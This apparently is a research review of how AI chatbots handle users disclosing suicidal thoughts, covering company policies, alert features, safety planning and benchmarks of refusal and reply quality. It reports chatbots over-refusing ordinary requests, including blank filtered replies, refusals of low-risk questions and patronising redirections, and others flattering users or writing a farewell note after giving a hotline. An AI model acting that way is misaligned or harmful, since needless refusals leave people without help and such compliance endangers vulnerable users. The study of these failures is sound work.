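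OpenAI published a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear and tells the user directly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers a calming exercise, suggests contacting a professional, a friend or the 988 crisis line, and asks which part feels most frightening. A topic ban would prevent this reply, because ChatGPT contradicts the delusion while continuing to discuss it.

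Continuing to talk is riskiest when the model does it badly, since each extra message could flatter or mislead the person, or make the chatbot a substitute for other people, as ChatGPT may have been for Sophie Rottenberg. Clinicians don't always agree on the right reply. When OpenAI had experts judge whether responses were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time.

### Measures that can accompany a reply

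A developer can combine most of these replies with other measures, such as switching the conversation to another model. Claims Journal's *OpenAI And Meta Say They're Fixing AI Chatbots* (2025) reported OpenAI's plan to send the most distressing conversations to more capable models, whatever the user's age. The company was doing so by late October 2025. Switching protects users of weaker models only if the system detects the crisis, and it may change the chatbot's manner in the middle of a painful conversation.

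An on-screen banner is gentler because the chatbot can continue the conversation while it is displayed. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss Claude's banner and that ignoring it doesn't affect their account. The banner offers helplines and a tool for making a safety plan. Once shown, it doesn't reappear for about two hours, which makes it less annoying for someone like a novelist writing about a crisis. Someone whose state worsens in that time would have to rely on Claude to mention a helpline in its replies.

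A pause is a suggestion to take a break. ChatGPT shows gentle reminders when a session has lasted a long time, which may interrupt a conversation that has become obsessive. But a pause would be a clumsy reply to someone who has just disclosed a crisis. The divorced user, for example, could easily read "maybe take a break" as "go away".

Alerts bring in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that the company began to release on 7 May 2026. It works as follows:

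1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asking them to check in. It includes no transcript.

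Human review should prevent many false alarms, and the user has both agreed beforehand and been warned. But the feature only helps people who set it up. Rottenberg hid how ill she was from the people closest to her, and it is hard to know whether she would have nominated any of them. An hour is also a long time for someone who may act within minutes, so ChatGPT still encourages users to contact a hotline or emergency services when appropriate.

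The strongest alert goes to the emergency services. Meta said in July 2026 that it was building a way to contact them when a conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests an imminent risk of suicide, whether the user is a teenager or an adult (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*). The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 such referrals in 2025. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared policies in February 2026, they knew of no company that contacted emergency services about chatbot conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy.

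A visit from first responders might save someone who is alone and about to act, but it could also frighten other people out of disclosing a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and that minority groups at higher risk of police violence have particular reason to fear a rescue. If users learn that a disclosure may bring the police, some of them will stop writing the messages that a detector needs to identify a crisis.

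### Asking about suicide and planning for safety

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether asking someone about suicide puts the idea into their head, and they have not found this effect. Many people worry that it does. If they were right, a chatbot that asked the divorced user a direct question could do harm, and avoiding the subject would be safer.

*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould et al., 2005) reports a randomised trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. One group answered a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other answered one without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who had seen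 the questions appeared less suicidal than those who hadn't.

Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about suicide. Small increases are hard to rule out, and the questions came from researchers and clinicians, not from a chatbot, which might ask an appropriate question and then respond badly. Still, the findings remove the main clinical reason for treating the word "suicide" as dangerous in itself.

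Saltz and Leibowicz describe Question, Persuade, and Refer, a method that trains people without a clinical licence to ask whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves, persuade them to accept help, and direct them to it. One person they consulted wondered whether chatbots could play this role without acting as emergency services. A chatbot that may not discuss suicide could refer someone to help but could not question them first, so it would not know what they need.

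Once someone has said yes, clinicians often make a safety plan with them. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown set out the standard version in *Safety Planning Intervention* (2012). The patient and the clinician write down, in the patient's own words:

1. warning signs that a crisis is developing
2. things the person can do alone to take their mind off it
3. people and places that offer distraction
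4. people they can ask for help
5. professionals and services to contact
6. ways to make their surroundings safer by putting distance between themselves and any means of harm

For the divorced user, the first entry might be Sunday evenings, after the children have gone back to their other parent. The second might be a shower and a familiar comedy, and the third a brother's kitchen or a café that stays open late. The entries are in this order so that the person starts with what they can manage alone and turns to other people if that fails. A person in immediate danger should skip these steps and get emergency help.

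Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested the plan with follow-up phone calls among 1,640 patients at nine emergency departments in US veterans' hospitals. Over six months, about 3% of patients who received both showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The researchers compared hospitals and did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

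As Saltz and Leibowicz put it, telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. Anthropic's banner also links to a planning tool from the non-profit Koko, which takes about five minutes, requires no account and receives nothing from the user's conversation with Claude. But the patients in the hospital study had a clinician to help them and staff who phoned afterwards, so a web form may not work as well. Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier and to use a helpline or emergency services if they are already in crisis.

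Saltz and Leibowicz also describe the "warm handoff", in which one provider puts the person directly in touch with the next. They cite research showing that this works significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Chatbots mostly give the person a phone number or a link, so the person still has to make contact themselves.

### Matching the reply to the person or the question

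Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the non-profit Now Matters Now and has had suicidal thoughts herself, wants chatbots to act less like therapists and do more to connect users with other people. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), she proposed that a chatbot first assess how urgent the situation is. Someone who is overwhelmed and planning to act today needs a different reply from someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go.

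For an acute crisis, she suggested that the chatbot talk about getting through the next ten minutes, offer to connect the person with 988, and share ways to lower stress while they are on the line. The more distressed the person is, the more firmly it should direct them towards human contact. It should also say every time that it is a machine. If a user asks it to become a therapist who never refers them to anyone, as Rottenberg did with "Harry", it should decline the role and help them think of someone to talk to.

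Whiteside reasons that a crisis narrows attention until suicide looks like the only way to stop the pain, and that people lose access to hope and to memories of having coped before. A long list of resources is therefore a lot for them to read. She prefers small steps, which she calls "Stop, Drop, and Roll". The person first stops anything that increases the danger, such as drinking or planning suicide, then calms the body with sleep, cold water or slow breathing, and then reconnects with another person or a healthy distraction.

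The proposal fits the clinical evidence well, but it depends on the chatbot judging urgency correctly, which is hard even for clinicians. Asking the person directly is probably the best way to improve that judgment. The proposal also depends on services that can take a direct handoff, and Whiteside wants chatbot companies to spend part of their funding on crisis lines so they can do this.

McBain's proposal in the Harvard Gazette interview would classify questions by risk instead of classifying people. For his study, 13 clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how likely an answer was to lead to self-harm. They rated asking which US state has the highest suicide rate as very low risk, for example, and asking for instructions as very high risk. McBain tentatively suggested that chatbots might answer adults' questions up to the high-risk level but never the very-high-risk ones, with a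 lower limit for minors. He cared more about who sets the limits, and wanted experts to agree on them and a medical association or a legislature to endorse them.

His ceiling for adults conflicts with Whiteside's position. Some questions in the high-risk group are about how lethal different means are, and Whiteside says that chatbots must block advice on methods "every time". Her argument is better, because researchers who need lethality figures can find them elsewhere, while withholding them may give a suicidal person more time.

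The two scales also measure different things. A calm epidemiologist may ask a very dangerous question, while the divorced user may be in great danger without having asked one. A developer could use McBain's scale to decide what information to withhold and Whiteside's to decide how to speak to the person. With only McBain's scale, a chatbot would have no reason to respond to the divorced user with any urgency.

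### What the companies do for adults

All four large US developers covered here withhold instructions for suicide and direct users in crisis to human help. They differ in how much else the chatbot does and in how much they publish about whether their approach works.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people to professional help while continuing to talk with them. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the October 2025 update by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or giving advice. OpenAI also made its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, more explicit that they should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) had earlier reported that the company planned to offer one-click access to emergency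 services and was exploring ways to connect users with licensed therapists.

Anthropic trains Claude to respond with compassion and point users towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should remain supportive when users express distress, on the clinical grounds that people in crisis need to feel heard and less isolated. Anthropic also works with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services, to make Claude's replies more nuanced rather than have Claude refuse to engage at all.

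Both companies published test results in late 2025. The table shows the share of replies that met each company's own standard.

| Company and test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| OpenAI: psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |
| Anthropic: single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
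| Anthropic: longer conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Anthropic: recovering a conversation that had gone wrong | 36% | 91% |

OpenAI's rows compare two versions of GPT-5 on conversations chosen to be difficult, and Anthropic's rows compare Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. The companies used different tests and standards, so the table can't show which company's chatbot is safer.

OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common in actual use. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on 630 replies from difficult conversations about these subjects found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. A separate OpenAI benchmark for messages expressing an intention to self-harm showed a smaller gain, from 87.4% to 93.3%. For that set of benchmarks, OpenAI uses language models to check that a reply contains nothing the company's policies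 disallow. A curt refusal might well pass, so the check measures safety better than helpfulness.

In Anthropic's tests, long conversations were much harder for models than single messages. Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single messages with clear risk but on 14% of longer conversations. Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, failed on 22% of the longer conversations. For the recovery test, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, and it responded appropriately in 73% of them. In the single-message tests, Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research.

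Newer models have not improved on every measure. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt in its own app had largely fixed the problem. Other companies that build apps on these models write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from those changes. In tests that covered many subjects besides self-harm, Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

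OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe replies in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm had increased by 50%, again without giving the starting rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says the model is better than its predecessor at both responding safely to unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. It is right to improve these two things together, but the overview gives no separate figures for self-harm.

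**Google** has moved towards keeping the conversation open. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz described its chatbot, Gemini, as redirecting likely suicide or self-harm prompts to crisis resources without continuing. In April, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a new interface. When Gemini detects a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, the user can call, text or chat with a hotline, or visit its website, with one touch. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, which suggests that the conversation is meant to continue. Google also trains Gemini to encourage people to seek help, and to separate subjective experience from fact without reinforcing false beliefs. The announcement commits $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines around the world, but gives no test results.

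**Meta** describes its policy mainly as prohibiting certain content and referring people to help. Its *Suicide prevention* page says that its AIs must not enable, encourage or endorse suicide or self-injury, and that they direct people who may be considering either one to helplines and professional organisations. Meta puts suicide and self-harm in its most serious risk category. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, covers the model behind Meta AI and states that violations in this category were below the company's launch thresholds in every language tested. Meta didn't publish the violation rates or the thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how strict the thresholds are. The test also counts breaches of content policy, so a chatbot could pass it by giving the divorced user only a hotline number.

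## Tests of refusal and engagement

Tests like Meta's do not measure over-refusal, the mistake of refusing or redirecting when a fuller reply would have been safe and more useful.

Researchers first measured over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) measure how often models refuse such prompts. A typical prompt might ask how to kill a process that has frozen a computer, and a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse. A model could get a perfect score by never refusing anything, so developers also have to test it on dangerous prompts. Recent models can do very well on harmless prompts, as Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's tests.

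Counting refusals makes sense when the user has asked for something, but the divorced user in the previous section had not. If the chatbot replied "That sounds hard, hang in there", the count would record engagement even though the reply ignores the suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz warned that refusing also has risks. Judd and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), add that continued conversation may help a suicidal impulse pass and encourage a lonely person to keep looking for help.

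### RAND's 30 questions

In 2024, Ryan McBain's team at RAND, a US research organisation, asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 questions that clinicians had rated for risk. The team put each question to each chatbot 100 times and counted how often it answered directly.

The study came out in August 2025, and news outlets drew opposite conclusions from it. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) emphasised the lowest- and highest-risk questions, where the chatbots mostly did what the clinicians would have wanted. McBain told the Harvard Gazette that none of them answered the very-high-risk questions. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* emphasised the high-risk questions, one level down, which ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini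 20%.

Gemini's low rate of answering high-risk questions is weak evidence of good judgement, even though it looks like the most careful of the three chatbots on those questions. McBain said that it generally didn't answer any of the questions, including low-risk ones, and a chatbot that avoids the whole subject would also have a low rate. A student who asked Gemini for a country's suicide rate might have got no answer.

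All three models are more than two years old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current ones. A repeat would be useful because the newer tests below focus on people who disclose distress and provide little evidence about people who just want information.

### Eight models and a clinician protocol

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, separated the two things that a simple count mixes up: whether a model engages, and whether what it writes is any good. They used real posts from three collections:

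- 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support one another
- 1,500 social media posts from a dataset for detecting self-harm
- 243 posts about self-harm from X, formerly Twitter

Eight models replied to each post under four conditions. The baseline prompt asked only for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The other three prompts added labels describing the post, a clinician protocol, or both. For the Reddit posts, the labels came from a classifier and named themes such as loneliness, self-hate or feeling like a burden. For the other posts, the label was a note that human annotators had found self-harm.

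GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, classified the replies by whether they engaged with the person. It was not shown which model or condition had produced each reply. The researchers define refusal broadly to include explicit refusals, replies that only refer the person to someone else, and generic sympathy that would fit almost any post. A reply that gives a hotline number counts as a refusal only if the number takes the place of engagement.

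GPT-5-nano also checked each reply for 29 possible faults in five groups: inattention to signs of danger or distress, bias, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement with harmful beliefs, and overconfidence. The researchers call the share of replies in which GPT-5-nano found at least one fault "response risk". This doesn't measure how often a person would come to harm.

The table gives the results for the Reddit posts. The last three columns show response risk.

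| Model | Refusals at baseline | Risk at baseline | Risk with labels | Risk with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
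| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

Three of the eight models produced most of the refusals. Across the three collections, Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five refused at most 2.9% of the time. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models that few people would choose to confide in, but a developer might well build a cheap app on one.

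MedGemma, a small Google model for medical uses, is the strongest evidence against judging models by their refusals. It refused fewer than 1% of the Reddit posts, yet had the highest response risk of all the models. Most of its faults were inattention, which means missing or mishandling a sign of trouble. GPT-5-nano found this fault in 57.8% of MedGemma's replies.

Labels made some models refuse less often without making their replies safer. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its response risk rose by 16 percentage points. On these posts, response risk rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none.

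The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the worse results. The prompt required the models to let the labels guide their tone but never to mention them. A model that complied by not mentioning suicide would look inattentive to the judge, and inattention is the measure on which the four models got worse. GPT-4o-mini's rate, for example, rose from 37.7% to 55.1%.

For the posts from X, labels cut Qwen3.5-9B's response risk from 15.7% to 3.7% but raised Gemma-3-27B's from 24.3% to 67.4%. Gemma's replies became slightly more attentive but much less accurate. The reported inaccuracies include irrelevant or untrustworthy support services and unwarranted advice to escalate. So a developer who adds a detector's output to a chatbot's prompt without instructions on how to respond could make the replies worse.

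The clinician protocol worked far better. On its own, it significantly reduced response risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and it also reduced refusals among the models that refused most. Both exceptions involved the posts from X. The response risk of gpt-oss-20b halved on those posts, but the collection is small and the drop could be due to chance. The response risk of Gemini-3.8-Flash hardly changed, from 16.9% to 16.5%.

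With only the protocol, a model had to choose whether to apply the crisis, elevated or standard instructions to a post. GPT-5-nano flagged inattention in 15.2% of Gemini's replies to posts from X, up from 7.8%, so Gemini may often have chosen too low a level. When the prompt stated the level, Gemini's response risk fell to 2.1%. With both the protocol and the stated level, all 24 combinations improved significantly.

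The crisis instructions limit the model to a "brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling" of no more than about 150 words. The model expresses concern, acknowledges the person's distress in a sentence or two, and directs them to emergency services if they might act. It then gives the 988 number, urges them to contact someone they trust, and asks whether they are safe right now. It is not allowed to offer coping exercises, general advice or help with problems.

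These instructions are close to what the previous section called redirection with sympathy, plus a question at the end. People who want chatbots to say less about suicide can fairly cite them, since clinicians helped write them and they scored well. But they also require the model to name the danger and ask about it, which a topic ban would prevent.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Under the protocol, models are instructed to notice danger, name it and recommend specific services, and they lose marks on the checklist for missing danger or recommending the wrong services, so the instructions partly covered what was being marked. Short replies in a set order also leave less room for factual mistakes. Still, I don't think the overlap between the instructions and the marking fully explains a drop from around 50% to around 3%.

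Goel and colleagues also found that suppressing refusal inside a model did not by itself make its replies safer.

### Scoring replies against what clinicians asked for

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) started from the help a person needs instead of a list of faults. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user writes once in 299 of them and three times in nearly all the others.

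For each conversation, a clinician also decided what a good reply should contain. A language model drafted a list of criteria from the clinician's notes, and the clinician then reworded 88.5% of them and added many more. Each list has 6 to 20 criteria, weighted from 1 to 20 by their importance in that conversation. Three AI judges decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion.

The score for a reply is

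score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is a criterion's weight and m is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a clinician set three criteria for the divorced user:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the 988 number | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the pain without agreeing that things are hopeless | 12 | 1 | 1 |
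| Suggests a small step for getting through tonight | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Reply A earns 22 of the 40 available points (55%), and Reply B earns 30 (75%). A model's overall score is its average over three attempts at each of the 718 conversations.

A blank reply scores zero. A flat refusal would score slightly higher on a real scoring list, because most lists include points for avoiding harmful suggestions and for not lecturing, but it would lose nearly all the other points.

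Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model 71.4%, and the worst, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. The clinicians' own example answers scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can satisfy the criteria. But the clinicians could see the criteria while they edited their answers, so their score isn't a fair measure of how a therapist would do.

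The criteria fall into seven dimensions, on which the models did very unevenly.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offering steps to reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
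| Saying it is not a clinician (disclaimers) | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models score near the maximum on both measures of what they should avoid, but much lower on de-escalation and providing resources, which require them to act. A test that checked only for harmful content would find little wrong with the median model, even though that model offered fewer than half of the calming steps clinicians wanted.

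The figure for disclaimers is probably the least important, although it looks the worst. The model that drafted the lists put a disclaimer in every one, whether or not the situation called for it. Clinicians then cut disclaimers to about 5% of the total weight, and leaving them out hardly changes the ranking. Someone who has just written about wanting to die may not need to be told in every reply that a chatbot isn't a therapist.

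De-escalation is harder to dismiss, but the two studies differ on what counts as a good reply. DistressBench gives points for steps that reduce distress, while Goel and colleagues' crisis instructions forbid coping exercises, so a model that followed them would lose many of those points. Clinicians worked on both studies, though Ursula Whiteside's small calming steps fit DistressBench better. Neither study measured whether anyone felt calmer, so neither can show which approach works better.

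### Recognising a crisis without giving enough help

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the distress. In 35.3% of those, the model missed at least one criterion for crisis resources. Even Muse Spark 1.2 missed at least one in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

The DistressBench team examined 200 of the conversations that fell short and found that most still included a referral. In 94.5% of them, the model had encouraged the user to contact some human source of help, and the other 5.5% contained no referral. In 77%, the model had named a crisis line or emergency service. The headline and summary of Nix (2026), *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, which say that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", can give the impression that a third of people in crisis are not directed to any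 help.

If that sample is typical, about 2% of the recognised crises ended with no referral (5.5% of 35.3%). Another 1% or so had a referral too weak for the danger the user had expressed. More often, the model gave generic advice where the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step. In a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, it had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one the judges score.

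The 35.3% also leaves out crises that a model didn't fully recognise. The paper's totals imply that models met every recognition criterion in only about two-thirds of the conversations where this measure applies. Some of the rest are real misses, but others may be disputes about wording, since clinicians disagreed more about recognition than about any other dimension. Some clinicians wanted the reply to name the danger, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without saying so.

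A further experiment suggests that the models could provide most of the missing help. The researchers showed each of 22 models one of its own replies next to a reply that met a criterion its own had failed, and asked which was the better message. Later they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the lost points, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but hadn't chosen it as the better message. Models may have learned a different standard for a good reply from the one clinicians use, which would help explain why written instructions made such a difference in Goel and colleagues' study. The experiment has its own bias, though, because the models' preferences depended partly on the length of the replies.

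### Blank replies

Outright refusal was rare in DistressBench, except that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The blank replies followed such a regular pattern that the researchers suspect a filter in front of the model caused them. They couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it.

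Fable 5 returned blank responses in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so the filter did not track suicide risk. A benchmark that treats refusal as safe would count all of these blank responses as successes.

The next version, Fable 5.1, gave blank replies only 1.7% of the time, and its overall score rose from 69.4% to 71.6%. But on the conversations where both versions replied, the newer one scored slightly lower, with 72.6% against 74.9%. As with the labelled Reddit posts, fewer refusals did not mean better replies.

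### How far to trust these scores

Both studies used AI judges to mark responses. This is a smaller concern for DistressBench, because its three judges together agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.73 against 0.64), and a different panel of judges produced almost the same ranking. Goel and colleagues used one small model for all their marking. They report that clinicians on the team reviewed the findings, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

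Reply length is a bigger problem. The models never see the list of criteria, so a long reply has more chances to meet them by chance. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, it dropped from first place to seventh. They think this adjustment goes too far, since a hotline number or a safety plan takes up space. But 747 words is a lot for someone in crisis to read, and Goel and colleagues' clinicians wanted about 150. A developer who trained a model to do well on DistressBench might end up with replies too long for a suicidal person to read.

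It is also unclear whether a higher score means a better reply overall. By the clinicians' own ratings, replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, modestly more than the 58.2% for replies they wouldn't send. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send. The judges can tell fairly reliably whether a reply includes a hotline number, but it is much harder to tell whether the whole message would help.

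The conversations have limits too. DistressBench's users are fictional and follow a fixed script whatever the model says, so they can't withdraw after a bad reply or be reassured by a good one. Goel and colleagues used real posts, but most were addressed to other people rather than to chatbots, and each model replied only once. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Single Turn* that users experience a refusal as a process with several phases, which a test of single replies will miss. DistressBench is entirely in English and assumes American crisis services. It also predates some current models, so it includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but not GPT-6 Astra.

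Most importantly, neither study measured how the responses affected people. A person who gets a suitable phone number and a kind word will probably do better than one who gets a blank screen, but we don't know how much better, or whether meeting 88% of a clinician's criteria helps people more than meeting 71%.

### Which failure is more common now

Recent general-purpose models are much more likely to give incomplete help than to refuse when someone discloses distress. Five of the eight models Goel and colleagues tested almost never refused, even when generic sympathy counted as refusal. In DistressBench, no model except Fable 5 gave a blank response more than 1.7% of the time, but the median model missed nearly 30% of what clinicians wanted, weighted by importance. The models also did about as well when the user's intent was explicitly harmful as when it was ambiguous, which suggests they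 weren't resorting to refusal in the most alarming cases.

Other tests had similar results. Rein and colleagues cite a study by Bentley and colleagues that tested ten general-purpose models using different conversations and a different scoring system. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. In an earlier study, reported in the Science News article *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and his colleagues posed as teenagers in trouble. General-purpose chatbots failed to refer them to appropriate resources in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse.

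I am less confident about two other situations. One is a plain request for information, which RAND found Gemini refusing in 2024 and for which there is little newer evidence. The other is an app whose developer has added its own filter or told the model to avoid the subject. Researchers usually test models through the interface that developers use, so they would miss these filters and instructions. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, compared this interface with the consumer apps of some large developers and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. That suggests the results for those developers' models apply reasonably well to their own apps, but the comparison did not cover the thousands of smaller products built on the models.

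In August 2026, Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions, some of them two years old. Newer models almost never encouraged suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older ones. But they still helped with writing about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and in a few cases they helped with a farewell note.

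Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot might express concern, recommend a hotline and then write the suicide note the user requested. This reply would count as good engagement in a simple tally of refusals and would earn points for including the hotline. Safe completion is meant to prevent such replies, but a developer who trains a model only to refuse less often could easily make them more common.

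## How users experience refusals and referrals to hotlines

Scoring a chatbot's replies reveals little about what people do after reading them. In two recent studies, researchers asked users directly. The samples were small, but together with older trials, the studies suggest that refusals often hurt users and that few people call a hotline because a program gave them its number.

### Five points where a refusal can go wrong

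For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025. They then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They define refusal as any failure to engage with a request in the way a user would expect from the context. This includes redirection and safe completions that move the conversation to another topic.

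Survey participants read short scenarios and rated the effect of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, long-term effects averaged 4.07 and short-term effects 3.49, so people seem to expect refusals to be more harmful at first than later.

All these averages are close to 4, the neutral point. Individual answers varied widely and the groups were small, so the gap between them could be due to chance. Users also judged scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots, while professionals judged a random selection. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever met a refusal when seeking support. The scenarios came from 11 news articles and 7 social media posts, most of them complaints, and people rarely post about refusals that helped them. The survey therefore can't show how often refusals cause harm.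 The interviews are more useful because they show how the harm comes about.

How users experience a refusal can depend on what they already think the chatbot is for. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbot characters, and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it wouldn't discuss something, he reacted with "how dare you? You're my friend". Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the outset. One therapist suggested that the explanation include signs that the chatbot has begun to do harm, much as a medicine label lists side effects.

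Users also felt that safeguards misread them. When a man in his late sixties or older remarked that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He stopped feeling that it was on his side and wondered who would use what he had told it. When a woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide asked about ritual uses of a prayer, it replied that it couldn't break curses for her. A broad ban on discussing metaphysics would produce many more replies like that. Interviewees wanted the chatbot to ask what someone means before refusing, as clinicians do when they assess suicide risk.

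Gentler refusals aren't always better. One woman felt ashamed when a chatbot flatly refused to discuss something, yet she came to prefer flat refusals to redirection because they at least let her know that she had set off a safeguard. Redirection was "camouflaged" in what looked like a normal reply. Interviewees suggested that the chatbot should attribute the refusal to its own limits and let the user keep talking. The companion chatbot Replika, for example, says that it is still learning how to talk about the topic. This avoids blaming the user, but it is misleading if the real reason is company policy. Another user suggested a more honest explanation, in which the chatbot says that it is an AI, that it makes mistakes, and that a mistake here might hurt the user.

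People's reactions to referrals depended on what help they could reach. The man who had mentioned his drinking felt "infantilized" when the chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew he could. Another man, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right. Most of the professionals supported referrals because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's advice, though one said that a bare phone number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Both groups wanted referrals to fit the person. One professional would ask whether the user would rather call 988 or text a crisis line, because even a small choice reminds people that they have some control.

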